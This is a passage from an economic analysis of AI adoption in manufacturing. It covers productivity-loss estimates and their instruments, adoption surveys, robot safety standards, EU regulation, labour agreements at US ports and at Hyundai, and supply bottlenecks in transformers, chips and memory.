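The study's most striking estimate is a 44% loss in productivity from using AI. To get it, McElheran and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that affects a plant's productivity only through how much AI the plant uses. Their instrument was whether the manager had named lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using it. Most plant managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, and few companies hired plant managers for AI skills in 2016, so whether a plant had those skills should have had little to do with how well it was run.

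Plants that did not report a lack of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index. Their value added, compared with similar plants, was lower by 0.064 in natural logarithms, or about 6%. If extra AI is the only reason for that gap, a full standard deviation of AI would cost 0.064 / 0.083, or about 0.77. Allowing for differences in machinery as well brings the estimate down to 0.587, and e^(−0.587) − 1 is −0.44, a loss of 44%. (MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, which summarises an earlier draft, gives around 60 points. That may be the 0.587 without the final conversion.)

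The 44% is therefore an extrapolation from two groups of plants whose AI use barely differed. A standard deviation of AI use is about twelve times the difference that expertise made, so any error caused by a flaw in the instrument is also multiplied by about twelve.

Even if the instrument is sound, the estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise. These make up about 3% of the sample, or roughly 850 plants. They were 42% more likely than the average plant to belong to a company with several plants, and 60% less likely to be highly digitised. They had the means to adopt AI but little data for it to learn from, so poor results would not be surprising.

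| Comparison | Plants or firms it describes | Productivity change for one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, 2021 | About 28,500 plants | −1.3% |
| The same firms, 2012 and 2017 | About 55,000 firms | −1.9% |
| Instrument, 2021 | The 3% or so of plants that adopt only if they have the expertise | −44% |

The survey measure may also be unreliable. The shares for the different barriers add up to almost exactly 100%, so each manager seems to have given only one answer. A manager who chose cost would then count as not lacking expertise, even if the plant had no AI skills. Managers who chose expertise may also be the ones who had looked into AI seriously, which ambitious and productive plants are more likely to do. Their plants would then outperform the rest for reasons unrelated to AI.

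McElheran and colleagues tested for this kind of problem in two groups where expertise made no difference to AI use, job shops (which make small batches to order) and firms with a single plant. If the instrument is sound, expertise should make no difference to productivity in these groups either, and they found no significant effect. But the margins of error are wide enough to include the 6% gap found in the full sample, so the test can't rule the problem out. For a typical plant that adopted AI in 2021, a loss of 1 to 2% has better support than one of 44%.

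### More stock, more robots, fewer workers

The same method shows that one standard deviation more AI raised the value of unfinished goods by $2.9 million in the plants it describes. American plants have spent decades reducing unfinished stock, so an increase suggests that work was no longer flowing smoothly. In the bracket plant, castings might pile up while someone rechecks the camera's rejects, or the manager might hold extra castings in case the camera rejects a whole batch.

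The number of robots rose by about half, from an average of fewer than two per plant. One would expect this if AI moved the bottleneck to another step. The workforce fell by about 43%, and annual profit fell by about $11 million, roughly what the average plant earns. These estimates all come from the same small group of plants and the same twelvefold extrapolation, so their direction is more credible than their size.

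AI can also reduce output while it learns. McElheran and colleagues give the example of a system that tunes a production line by trying new settings. If a plant let such a system adjust its furnace, some trial temperatures would produce worse castings than the old setting, and the plant would have to scrap those castings before the system found a better temperature.

Losses at one plant may come with gains at another. Within firms that used AI, plants that had not adopted it had about 40% higher labour productivity. McElheran and colleagues think one plant's learning may help the others. The estimate depends on a second instrument derived from the first, so it deserves the same caution. If the effect is real, a head office could reasonably keep a system that a plant manager wants to remove.

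### Older plants and lost routines

Younger firms did much better than older ones. When firms are compared with their own past, one standard deviation more AI changes productivity by roughly 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age). This implies a gain of about 3% for a five-year-old firm, no change for a 13-year-old firm and a loss of about 4% for a 50-year-old firm. The average firm was 25 years old. Firms expanding into new markets or products also lost less than others, but competing on low cost did not significantly reduce losses.

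Using an instrumental variable, McElheran and colleagues found no significant productivity loss at plants younger than 25 years, and an extra loss of 68% at older ones. The average plant was 29 years old, so many American factories fall into the older group.

Part of the reason seems to be that older plants dropped management routines that had worked. More AI reduced their score for structured management by 0.83 standard deviations. The biggest losses were in practices that involve line workers, such as having them review performance figures and making sure everyone knows the production targets. Economists who studied an American car plant had earlier found that workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to fix stations for everyone. If a plant uses an AI system to manage quality, the manager may see less need for the whiteboard, and the plant then loses any knowledge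 workers had that isn't in the system.

McElheran and colleagues calculate that these lost routines explain about half of the loss at older plants. They multiply the 0.83 by 0.477, an earlier estimate of how much such practices raise productivity. The product, about 0.40 on a logarithmic scale, converts to a 32% loss, which they compare with the 68%. An April 2025 draft of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the share at about one-third. The smaller share is probably the better description, because percentage losses can't be added together as logarithmic ones can. On the logarithmic scale, the routines account for 0.40 of a total of 1.13, or 35%.

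Better AI would do least to remove this part of the dip. A more accurate camera would cause fewer false alarms, and a better tuning system would waste fewer castings. But whether the night shift still meets to discuss its targets depends on the plant's managers, as it did when Jaikumar compared American and Japanese factories in the 1980s.

### Lost output or unmeasured investment

These losses look like the initial dip in a productivity J-curve, before the recovery. In a 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained such curves largely as a measurement problem. A firm that adopts a technology with many uses also has to invest in things that accountants don't record as assets, such as training, cleaned-up data and new procedures.

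Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 brackets a day, or ten each. When the factory adopts an AI camera, ten of them spend a year labelling photographs and rewriting procedures, and the other 90 make 900 brackets a day. Measured productivity falls to nine brackets per worker. If statisticians counted the ten workers' output as an investment worth 100 brackets a day, productivity would not have fallen. Later the ten return to the line, and the new data and procedures help all 100 workers make 1,100 brackets a day. Measured productivity rises to 11, though part of the gain is the return on an investment that nobody recorded. So measured productivity is too low during the investment and too high afterwards.

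The other explanation is that the plant really loses output. If the 90 workers make only 850 brackets a day because the camera keeps stopping the line, the plant loses 50 brackets a day, and no change in the accounts would recover them. McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour this explanation for factories.

The evidence supports this account, though it can't show how much of the dip each explanation accounts for. Lower profit fits both, since a firm pays for training either way. But a pile of unfinished castings is hard to describe as an investment in future output. The lost routines are even harder to fit into the measurement account, because under that account plants build up know-how during the dip, and the older plants were losing it.

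Whether the dip is a real loss or exists only in the statistics affects how fast AI is likely to spread. A real loss gives managers a reason to let competitors adopt AI first, especially managers who answer for late deliveries. A manager who knew the plant well would have no reason to fear a purely statistical dip. Such waiting was probably also part of why factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

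### Growth after the dip

McElheran and colleagues also looked at how firms that used AI in 2017 had changed by 2021. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 0.8% more employment growth over the four years, 0.5% more revenue growth and 0.3% more labour productivity growth. Employment in manufacturing as a whole shrank by 1.5% over the same period.

Young firms gained most, though the difference between young and old firms is only weakly significant. The paper's headline figure for young firms, about 2% more growth in labour productivity, is its formula's value for a one-year-old firm. The formula gives about 0.8% at ten years and about 0.3% at 25 years.

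On average, firms that adopted AI lost about 1.9% in productivity between 2012 and 2017 and gained 0.3% between 2017 and 2021, so by 2021 they had recovered less than a fifth of the loss. The two figures use different measures of productivity, and the data don't record the year each firm adopted AI, so they can't show when productivity began to recover. The data fit a slow recovery better than a quick rebound.

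Even the 0.3% may be too high, because it covers only firms that survived until 2021. Suppose that 90 of 100 AI users grow by 3% and the other ten would shrink by 20%. The average for all 100 is 0.7%. If the ten close before 2021, the average for the remaining firms is 3%, and AI users appear to do better than non-users that all grew by 1%. The estimate would instead be too low if firms without AI closed more often. McElheran and colleagues expect some upward bias to remain and warn that the long-term effects could be "less rosy" than their estimates. The pandemic also fell within these four years, and early AI users may have coped with it better for other reasons, such as already selling online.

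### How many manufacturers use AI now

Official figures on AI use in manufacturing vary widely. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies using artificial intelligence, by industry* reports that 95.2% of manufacturing companies did not use AI in 2021, which leaves 4.8% that did. In the same year, 22.8% of plants used AI. One reason for the gap is that a large company counts once, however many plants it has. The surveys' questions probably contribute too. The plant survey asked about AI one function at a time and named specific technologies, including automated guided vehicles, so some managers may have counted carts that only follow a fixed route.

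The main official source for recent years is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. Until late 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, points out that this left out uses such as writing marketing material or organising accounts. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions". Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the rate for manufacturing then jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, the largest proportional jump among the five sectors he compared. That implies a rise from about 4.7% to about 12.2%. So more than half of the manufacturers that reported using AI were probably using it only in the office, where it can't affect the speed of a production line.

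Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) also gives roughly 12% for manufacturing, from a supplement to the same survey. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places manufacturing in the lower half of industries. Other surveys get much higher numbers because they ask different people. The Dallas Fed (2026) found that 56.8% of Texas manufacturers used AI in May 2026, up from 28.2% in April 2024, but only 74 firms replied. Allen's figures from a household survey imply that about 40% of manufacturing workers used generative AI at work in November 2025.

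| Who answered | What counts as use | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing companies | Any use | 2021 | 4.8% |
| Manufacturing plants | Any of a list of uses | 2021 | 22.8% |
| Manufacturing businesses | In producing goods or services | September 2025 | About 4.7% |
| Manufacturing businesses | In any business function | Late 2025 | About 12% |
| Manufacturing workers | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | About 40% |
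| Texas manufacturers (74 replies) | Any current use | May 2026 | 56.8% |

AI use has kept growing in 2026. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of all businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks each release, puts the rate at 24.6% in early October and 25.0% by 1 November. If manufacturing grew in proportion, about 17% of manufacturers now use AI somewhere in the business. Because of an executive order, the two latest surveys asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate hardly moved, so the new name seems not to have confused many respondents. Willison also calculates that about 40% of firms with 250 or more employees now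 use AI.

### Studies that find no dip

Newer research on firms of all kinds finds little sign of a loss. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

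The survey's findings conflict less with the factory results than they seem to. The survey covers far more than manufacturing, and the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which would hardly disrupt anyone's routines. A loss of 1 or 2% is also easy to miss in a year when orders rise or fall by 10%. McElheran and colleagues could detect it only by comparing tens of thousands of plants and firms.

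*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census supplement and found that firms that used AI more broadly performed better. This correlation can't settle whether AI helped, because the same pattern in the 2021 plant data disappeared when McElheran and colleagues compared plants of similar size in the same industry. The paper also found that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI. But employment was more likely to be falling at firms that had put AI into more of their business functions or had invested in changing their operations around it. That fits the job cuts in the factory data, where AI was part of production.

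The strongest reason to expect a smaller dip today is that the technology has changed. The plant survey dates from 2021 and the performance data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so the AI in these studies is mostly prediction software for jobs such as inspection, maintenance and sales forecasting. Plants had to collect their own data before that software was useful. Staff can use a language model without collecting data first, and they can start in the office without changing the production line. Coding agents could also reduce the cost of connecting AI to old equipment. The 1.33% and the 44% are therefore poor forecasts for a plant that adopts AI in 2026.

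The results probably still apply best to AI that takes over part of production. Even if a robot learns its task from demonstrations, the stations around it have to adjust to its pace, and someone has to decide what happens to the routines of the workers it replaces. No official survey has yet linked this newer kind of AI to factories' production records, so the depth of the dip in factories that adopt it is unknown.

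## How do safety rules and labour agreements set the pace?

A robot that learned its job from demonstrations still has to be safe for the people near it before a plant can rely on it, and in some plants the workers' union also has to accept it. Better software shortens these steps less than it shortens programming.

### Approving one robot cell

A robot cell is a robot together with its gripper, the machines it serves and whatever keeps people out of its way. The cell in the payback calculation, for example, uses AI vision to load castings into a machine tool. The main international safety standard for robot cells is ISO 10218, revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, Part 1 is for companies that make robots and Part 2 is for integrators. A robot that meets Part 1 can still be part of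 a dangerous cell, because much of the danger comes from the gripper, the casting and the space around them.

The integrator starts with a risk assessment that lists everything people do near the robot, including cleaning, repairs and clearing jams. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how badly it could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.

Next, the integrator decides how to reduce the risks. The robot can run at full speed behind a fence with a door that stops it when opened. A laser scanner removes the need for a fence but takes more floor space, because the robot must stop before a person walking at about 1.6 metres a second can reach it. If the scanner reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in 0.5, the person covers 0.96 metres, so the scanner must detect people at least that far away, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm.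 The third option is to make the robot slow and gentle enough to touch someone without harm. But a three-metre movement that takes 1.5 seconds at two metres a second takes 12 seconds at a quarter of a metre a second, which may be too slow for the line.

Anything that protects people by stopping or slowing the robot is a safety function, and the worse the injury it prevents, the more reliable it must be. Industrial robots are commonly required to meet performance level d, a grade in the related standard ISO 13849-1 that allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Nobody can show that by trial, because it would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the components' failure records, and they usually duplicate the circuit so that one stuck relay can't disable the stop.

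The integrator then validates the cell by opening the door while the robot is moving, measuring how long the robot takes to stop while carrying the heaviest casting, and disconnecting a wire to check that the fault stops the robot. In Europe, the manufacturer of the cell then signs a declaration that it complies with the law and attaches the CE mark. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, counts a plant that builds a machine for its own use as the manufacturer, so a plant that builds its own cell without an integrator takes on that legal responsibility.

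Some of this work comes back whenever the cell changes.

| Change | What the plant or integrator has to repeat |
|---|---|
| New bracket of similar size and weight | A check that the risk assessment still holds |
| Heavier bracket or longer gripper | The stopping test and the safety distances |
| Gripper with sharp edges | The risk assessment for contact, and perhaps the guarding |
| New vision model, with the scanner and fence unchanged | A check that the robot can't make new dangerous movements |
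| New model that decides when to slow down for people | The reliability evidence and the full validation |

Repeating the safety approval after each change can cost more than the first approval. In the payback example with three new brackets a year, $5,000 of safety work per change would cut the yearly saving from $36,000 to $21,000 and lengthen the payback period from 6.7 years to 11.4.

### Learned and walking robots

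The reliability calculation has no simple equivalent for a neural network. Engineers can look up how quickly a relay wears out, but they have no table for how often a network will fail in situations its training did not prepare it for. So integrators usually leave safety to conventional equipment. The AI chooses the movements, and a separate controller stops the robot if it goes too fast or leaves its permitted space, regardless of the AI's commands.

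This arrangement works well for one known job but less well for a robot that can pick up anything. A speed that is safe with a plastic bin in the gripper may not be safe with a hot casting or a blade. The integrator can't list the hazards if nobody knows what the robot will be holding next year.

The usual safe response to a robot fault is to cut the power. A fixed arm then brakes and stays where it is, but a robot on two legs falls over. One that is 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within about that distance, and the danger zone moves with it. The International Organization for Standardization started a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 dealt mainly with other matters, which ANSI, the American standards body, lists as clearer requirements for safety functions, two classes of robot with different requirements,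 cybersecurity, and rules for robots that work alongside people.

### European law in December 2026

The Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, after a correction moved the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, an Austrian machine safety company. It requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one of them is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, as Cristal Standards (2025) points out, so a supplier can't be sure whether the category includes a model that was trained in a laboratory and doesn't change in the factory.

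The EU's AI Act, which imposes strict duties on "high-risk" AI, would have applied to the same machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of most of the Act, and the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

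| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products, and the latest date for the equivalent machinery rules |

As of December 2026, a robot cell that uses AI still has to meet the 2006 directive, and the special requirements for high-risk AI in machinery are up to 20 months away. Those requirements will not apply to every AI system. Under the July amendment, an AI system used only for quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function, so the bracket camera would normally be exempt, though perhaps not if a missed crack could injure someone.

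### Why medicine makers freeze their models

Factories that make medicines must control changes more strictly than most. If a company that fills vials with an injectable drug wants to replace its inspectors with a camera that looks for cracks and floating particles, it must first show that the camera finds defects at least as well as the inspectors do. This is required because patients can't check a vial themselves. Once the camera is in use, nobody may alter the system without change control.

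An engineer who wants to update the camera's software files a request, and the quality department, which is independent of production, decides what the change could affect. Engineers write down the tests and pass marks before testing starts. If the new version passes, the company updates its procedures, retrains operators and gets the quality department's approval to use it. A change to something the company described to the medicines regulator may also need the regulator's approval.

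A programmer can often show that an update to ordinary software affects only one function, so the company retests only that function. But retraining a neural network can change its response to any image, and a version that is better on average may miss a kind of glass fragment that the old one caught. Showing that the new version catches at least 99% of each of ten kinds of defect takes about 300 vials with each kind, or 3,000 in total, without a miss.

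The company can keep those vials and reuse them, so later tests may take only a day or two. The paperwork and approvals take longer. If they take eight weeks and the supplier releases a new model every four, the company can adopt at most every other version, even if it runs approvals all year round. Most companies would probably freeze the model and update it once or twice a year. Freezing does little harm if the model is improving slowly, but Xiaomi's robots halved their failure rate every seven or eight weeks. If that pace continued, a model frozen for six months would by then fail roughly ten to thirteen times as often as the newest version.

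European regulators have leaned towards requiring AI models to stay fixed once in use. A draft annex on AI to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, which the Commission published for comment in July 2025, would limit critical tasks to models that do not learn in use and always give the same output for the same input. It would also exclude generative AI from those tasks.

Regulators can also approve a plan for updates instead of each update. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices describe future changes and the tests for them in advance, then make those changes without a new application. The Machinery Regulation could allow something similar. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes digital changes only if they were "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". A robot maker that plans its software updates and tests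 them across the range it has declared could avoid many repeat assessments, but only for changes it can foresee.

### The East Coast port contract

Labour agreements affect timing more directly than safety rules do, because some agreements contain dates. In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days at ports on the US East and Gulf coasts. They suspended the strike after winning a 62% pay rise over six years, but automation remained in dispute until January.

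The union feared that machines, especially semi-automated cranes, would replace its members. Port operators and shipping companies argued that US ports were falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025).

Nearly 99% of voting members of the International Longshoremen's Association approved a contract that runs until 30 September 2030, according to the union's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that the contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". Ports may introduce other technology, including semi-automated cranes, but an unnamed source told Fortune that they must hire new workers when they do.

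The hiring rule may slow ports down more than the ban. A terminal that has to hire workers along with its new cranes can't recover the cost through savings on wages, so it has to handle containers faster or stack them more tightly. More capable AI would not shorten the contract, although the two sides could renegotiate early. In the AI 2027 scenario, robot output starts growing rapidly in mid-2028, more than two years before the contract expires.

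### Hyundai and the Atlas robots

Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, the maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026 the group announced that Atlas would start work at its plant in Georgia by 2028, with wider use by 2030 (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Two weeks later the union at Hyundai's Korean plants declared that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites without an agreement" (The Korea Times, 2026).

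Hyundai's union said the robots were meant to cut labour costs, and it wanted assurances that nobody would lose a job or face worse conditions because of them. According to Leggett (2026), Hyundai said it wanted the robots to take on riskier work and reduce physical strain. In the wage talks, it argued that it needed the technology to stay competitive. Its operating profit had fallen by 30.8% in the first quarter under US tariffs, and Chinese carmakers were gaining on it. Lee (2026) explains in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that management found a job guarantee hard to accept because it would limit later changes to the workforce.

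The union's practical demands were narrower than a ban. Pearl (2026) describes two of them in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*. The union wanted monthly salaries instead of hourly pay, so that workers would not earn less if robots reduced their hours, and a retirement age of 65 instead of 60. More than 86% of the roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike in June.

Hyundai's union struck for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry sources who put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. Hyundai's own estimate of lost sales was a little over 1 trillion won.

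It is unclear how much of the Hyundai strike was about robots. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, treats them as the cause. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, reports that Hyundai said the strikers' demands concerned pay and conditions. The union was also demanding a bonus worth 30% of the company's annual profit, so there would probably have been a dispute even without the Atlas robots.

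The two sides settled on 25 August. Hyundai promised to share information about new technology with the union and respond to changes jointly, and agreed with it to create 500 technical jobs at Korean plants over two years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*). The retirement age will rise to 65 only if the law changes. Press accounts of the deal don't mention a veto over robots or guaranteed employment. Union members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*).

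The union has not delayed Atlas so far. The Georgia date is still 2028, and Hyundai had not yet scheduled any Atlas robots for Korea. The 500 jobs equal about 1.3% of the union's membership. But Hyundai learned from the strikes how much a dispute could cost if it tried to install robots in Korea without the union's consent, and it now has to keep the union informed of its plans as they develop.

Labour agreements can also set the date for introducing a technology. In 2023 Hyundai and the same union agreed to introduce, from 2026, "hypercasting", which makes large sections of a car body in one piece, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*.

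### How much the rules slow adoption

The best test would compare the same technology under looser and stricter rules, and US ports allow a rough version of that comparison. Day Pitney's *Experts Say Tentative Dockworkers Deal Strikes Balance* notes that several terminals on the West Coast, where a different union represents dockworkers, are fully automated. The East Coast contract forbids such terminals. This shows that labour agreements can decide whether a technology is deployed at all, but not how many East Coast ports would have automated without the ban. Even on the West Coast, many terminals have not.

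Hyundai, a second case, will use the same robot first in Georgia, where the Korean union has no say, and later elsewhere. But the Georgia plant is new, which makes any automation easier, and US tariffs give Hyundai another reason to invest there.

However, strict rules and strong unions are compatible with heavy automation, at least over several decades. In 2023, South Korea had 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and Germany had 429, compared with 295 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. South Korea and Germany both have powerful unions in their car industries, and Germany also applies EU machinery law. Both countries also make a lot of cars and electronics, which are well suited to robotic production, so the figures don't show that strict rules help automation.

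Only 1% of managers in the Census Bureau's 2021 survey named uncertainty about rules or standards as their main obstacle to AI. That figure probably understates the effect of regulation on robots. Most AI in 2021 was software that could not hurt anyone, and a manager who has to pay for fences, scanners and validation may well choose "cost" as the answer. Intel found that safety concerns had delayed robots at 55% of companies, but this doesn't show how much of the delay came from regulation, because companies that want to avoid injuring workers would do much of this safety work without any law.

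Some in the industry argue that detailed rules speed up adoption. In Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the robot maker says that clarity "evens the playing field" because buyers can compare suppliers who all meet the same standard. The trade association's announcement, *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, claims that the more explicit text makes compliance more straightforward. Both claims come from people who sell robots. The new Part 2 also has three times as many pages as the old one, according to IDEC, which sells safety equipment, so a small integrator has much more to learn before its first project.

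The EU's postponement of its AI rules is better evidence, because lawmakers were admitting a problem they had caused by setting the duties for high-risk AI before the technical standards were ready. In the July 2026 amendment, they acknowledged that the missing standards made compliance more burdensome than expected and risked a significant increase in costs. European law normally presumes that a machine complies if its maker followed the official standard. Without one, the maker has to argue from first principles that its machine is safe and can't be sure the authorities will agree.

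If a type of machine poses a serious risk, the lack of an official standard is also one of the grounds for requiring an outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation. A plant that wants a walking robot among its workers is in much this position now, so even a strict standard would probably get these robots into factories sooner than no standard.

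## Which physical supplies limit how fast AI can spread?

A plant that has a safety standard to follow and its union's agreement still needs someone to build the robot and the computers that run its software. Both depend on long supply chains, and a shortage at one point can delay everything after it.

### How a supply chain limits growth

Orders can double in a month, but a supplier has to build new capacity before it can deliver more. Suppose a company makes 1,000 transformers a year and orders rise to 1,500 a year. Making more takes a new hall, new winding machines and trained people, which together might take two years. By then 1,000 orders are waiting. If the new hall lifts output to 1,750 a year, the company can clear only 250 of those old orders each year, so the shortage lasts another four years, or six in total.

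Lead time is the wait between ordering something and receiving it. When a project needs several parts, their lead times overlap if the buyer orders them together and add up if one step can't start until another ends. The sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest determines the finishing date.

Shortages also distort orders. Suppose three developers each need 100 transformers, and the maker delivers only half of what each one orders. Each developer soon learns to order 200. The maker then has orders for 600 against a real need of 300. If it builds enough capacity for 600, half will stand idle once the developers cancel their extra orders. Suppliers who have been through this discount what customers tell them. But sometimes a doubled order reflects real need, and then the supplier's caution prolongs the shortage.

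### A data centre that waits for one transformer

Suppose a developer starts work on a data centre in January 2027 and, on the first day, orders the transformer that will connect it to the grid.

| Step | Can start after | Takes | Done by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | The start | 6 months | 6 |
| Building | Permits | 12 months | 18 |
| Cooling and servers | Building | 4 months | 22 |
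| Transformer delivery | The start | 30 months | 30 |
| Switching on and testing | Everything above | 2 months | 32 |

The data centre would open in month 24 if a transformer were in stock, but it has to wait for one and opens in month 32. It would still open in month 32 if the builders finished in six months instead of twelve, or if an AI system did the design in a week.

If the servers cost $3 billion and lose a quarter of their value each year as better chips come out, leaving them idle for eight months while waiting for a transformer costs about $500 million. A large transformer costs a few million, so the developer would pay ten times the price for an earlier place in the queue, but that only pushes another buyer back. Spending more helps if it buys a substitute, such as rented gas generators, or persuades the maker to expand. A careful developer would avoid most of the $500 million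 loss by ordering the servers later, but would still face the eight-month delay.

### Chips and packaging

Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Another step, called packaging, joins each processor to stacks of fast memory (high-bandwidth memory). A shortage of wafers, packaging or memory is enough to stop production.

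The scarcest step has changed from year to year. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chip production in 2025, while processors were in adequate supply, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In January 2026, TSMC's managers told investors that the company's wafers had become the main bottleneck. They did not think electricity was the main constraint, because the big cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier (summarised in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). In April, t.media reported that demand for TSMC's packaging was growing by about 80% a year and that the company was trying to triple capacity. That month, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said a new chip plant takes two to three years to build.

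TSMC tries to guard against inflated orders by checking whether customers could use the chips. In October, after looking at customers' finances, construction and access to power, it said that demand still exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The company had a reason to sound confident, since Asian chip shares were falling that day on doubts about AI spending. But it is also spending $60–64 billion on plant and equipment this year, about twice what it spent in 2024. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that it kept that budget unchanged while raising its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44%.

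The new plants will open slowly. TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere over the next few years. One of them, announced in October, should start production in the first half of 2028. The second Arizona plant will start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of the latest schedule, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. When TSMC announced that plant in 2022, it was aiming for 2026.

### How fast computing has grown

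Despite these shortages, the supply of AI computing has grown very fast. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

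That estimate covers new sales. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total of all chips in use had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In November it estimated that over the latest year, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Agents must keep a lot of text in memory, and newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in raw calculation.

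TSMC's capacity has historically grown by only 5 to 9% a year, according to 박. Computing power was able to grow much faster because AI chips took over wafers that used to go to other products, and because each new chip does more. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because each chip was about 20% more powerful on average.

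AI chip production can't grow for long by taking wafers from other products. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones bring in 21% (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). If TSMC switched entirely to high-performance computing, that business would grow by less than half. After that, growth has to come from better chips and new plants. Wei said he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders.

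A shortage of these chips affects factories mostly indirectly. The camera that inspects brackets runs on one small computer beside the line, but the AI agents that might write an integrator's controller code run in data centres. Epoch AI argued in 2026 that demand from agents could soon exceed what the installed chips can supply and raise prices. If that happens, a small integrator will have to bid against software companies and banks for computing.

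### Memory

Memory is the clearest example of AI's growth taking supplies from other buyers. Micron, a memory maker, estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the kind used for AI, needs roughly three times as much wafer area per unit of storage as ordinary memory. If a factory moves 30 of its 100 wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, phone and PC makers lose 30% of their supply, while AI buyers gain only as much storage as 10 wafers of ordinary memory would provide. The research firm IDC warned of this trade-off in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) and expected the supply of DRAM, the main kind of memory, to grow by only 16% in 2026.

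IDC has changed its phone forecasts a lot since then. The August figure for 2027 is calculated from IDC's later statement that it had cut that forecast by 72 million phones.

| IDC forecast made in | Phone shipments in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +2% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | About −3% |
| December 2026 | −14% | −12.6% |

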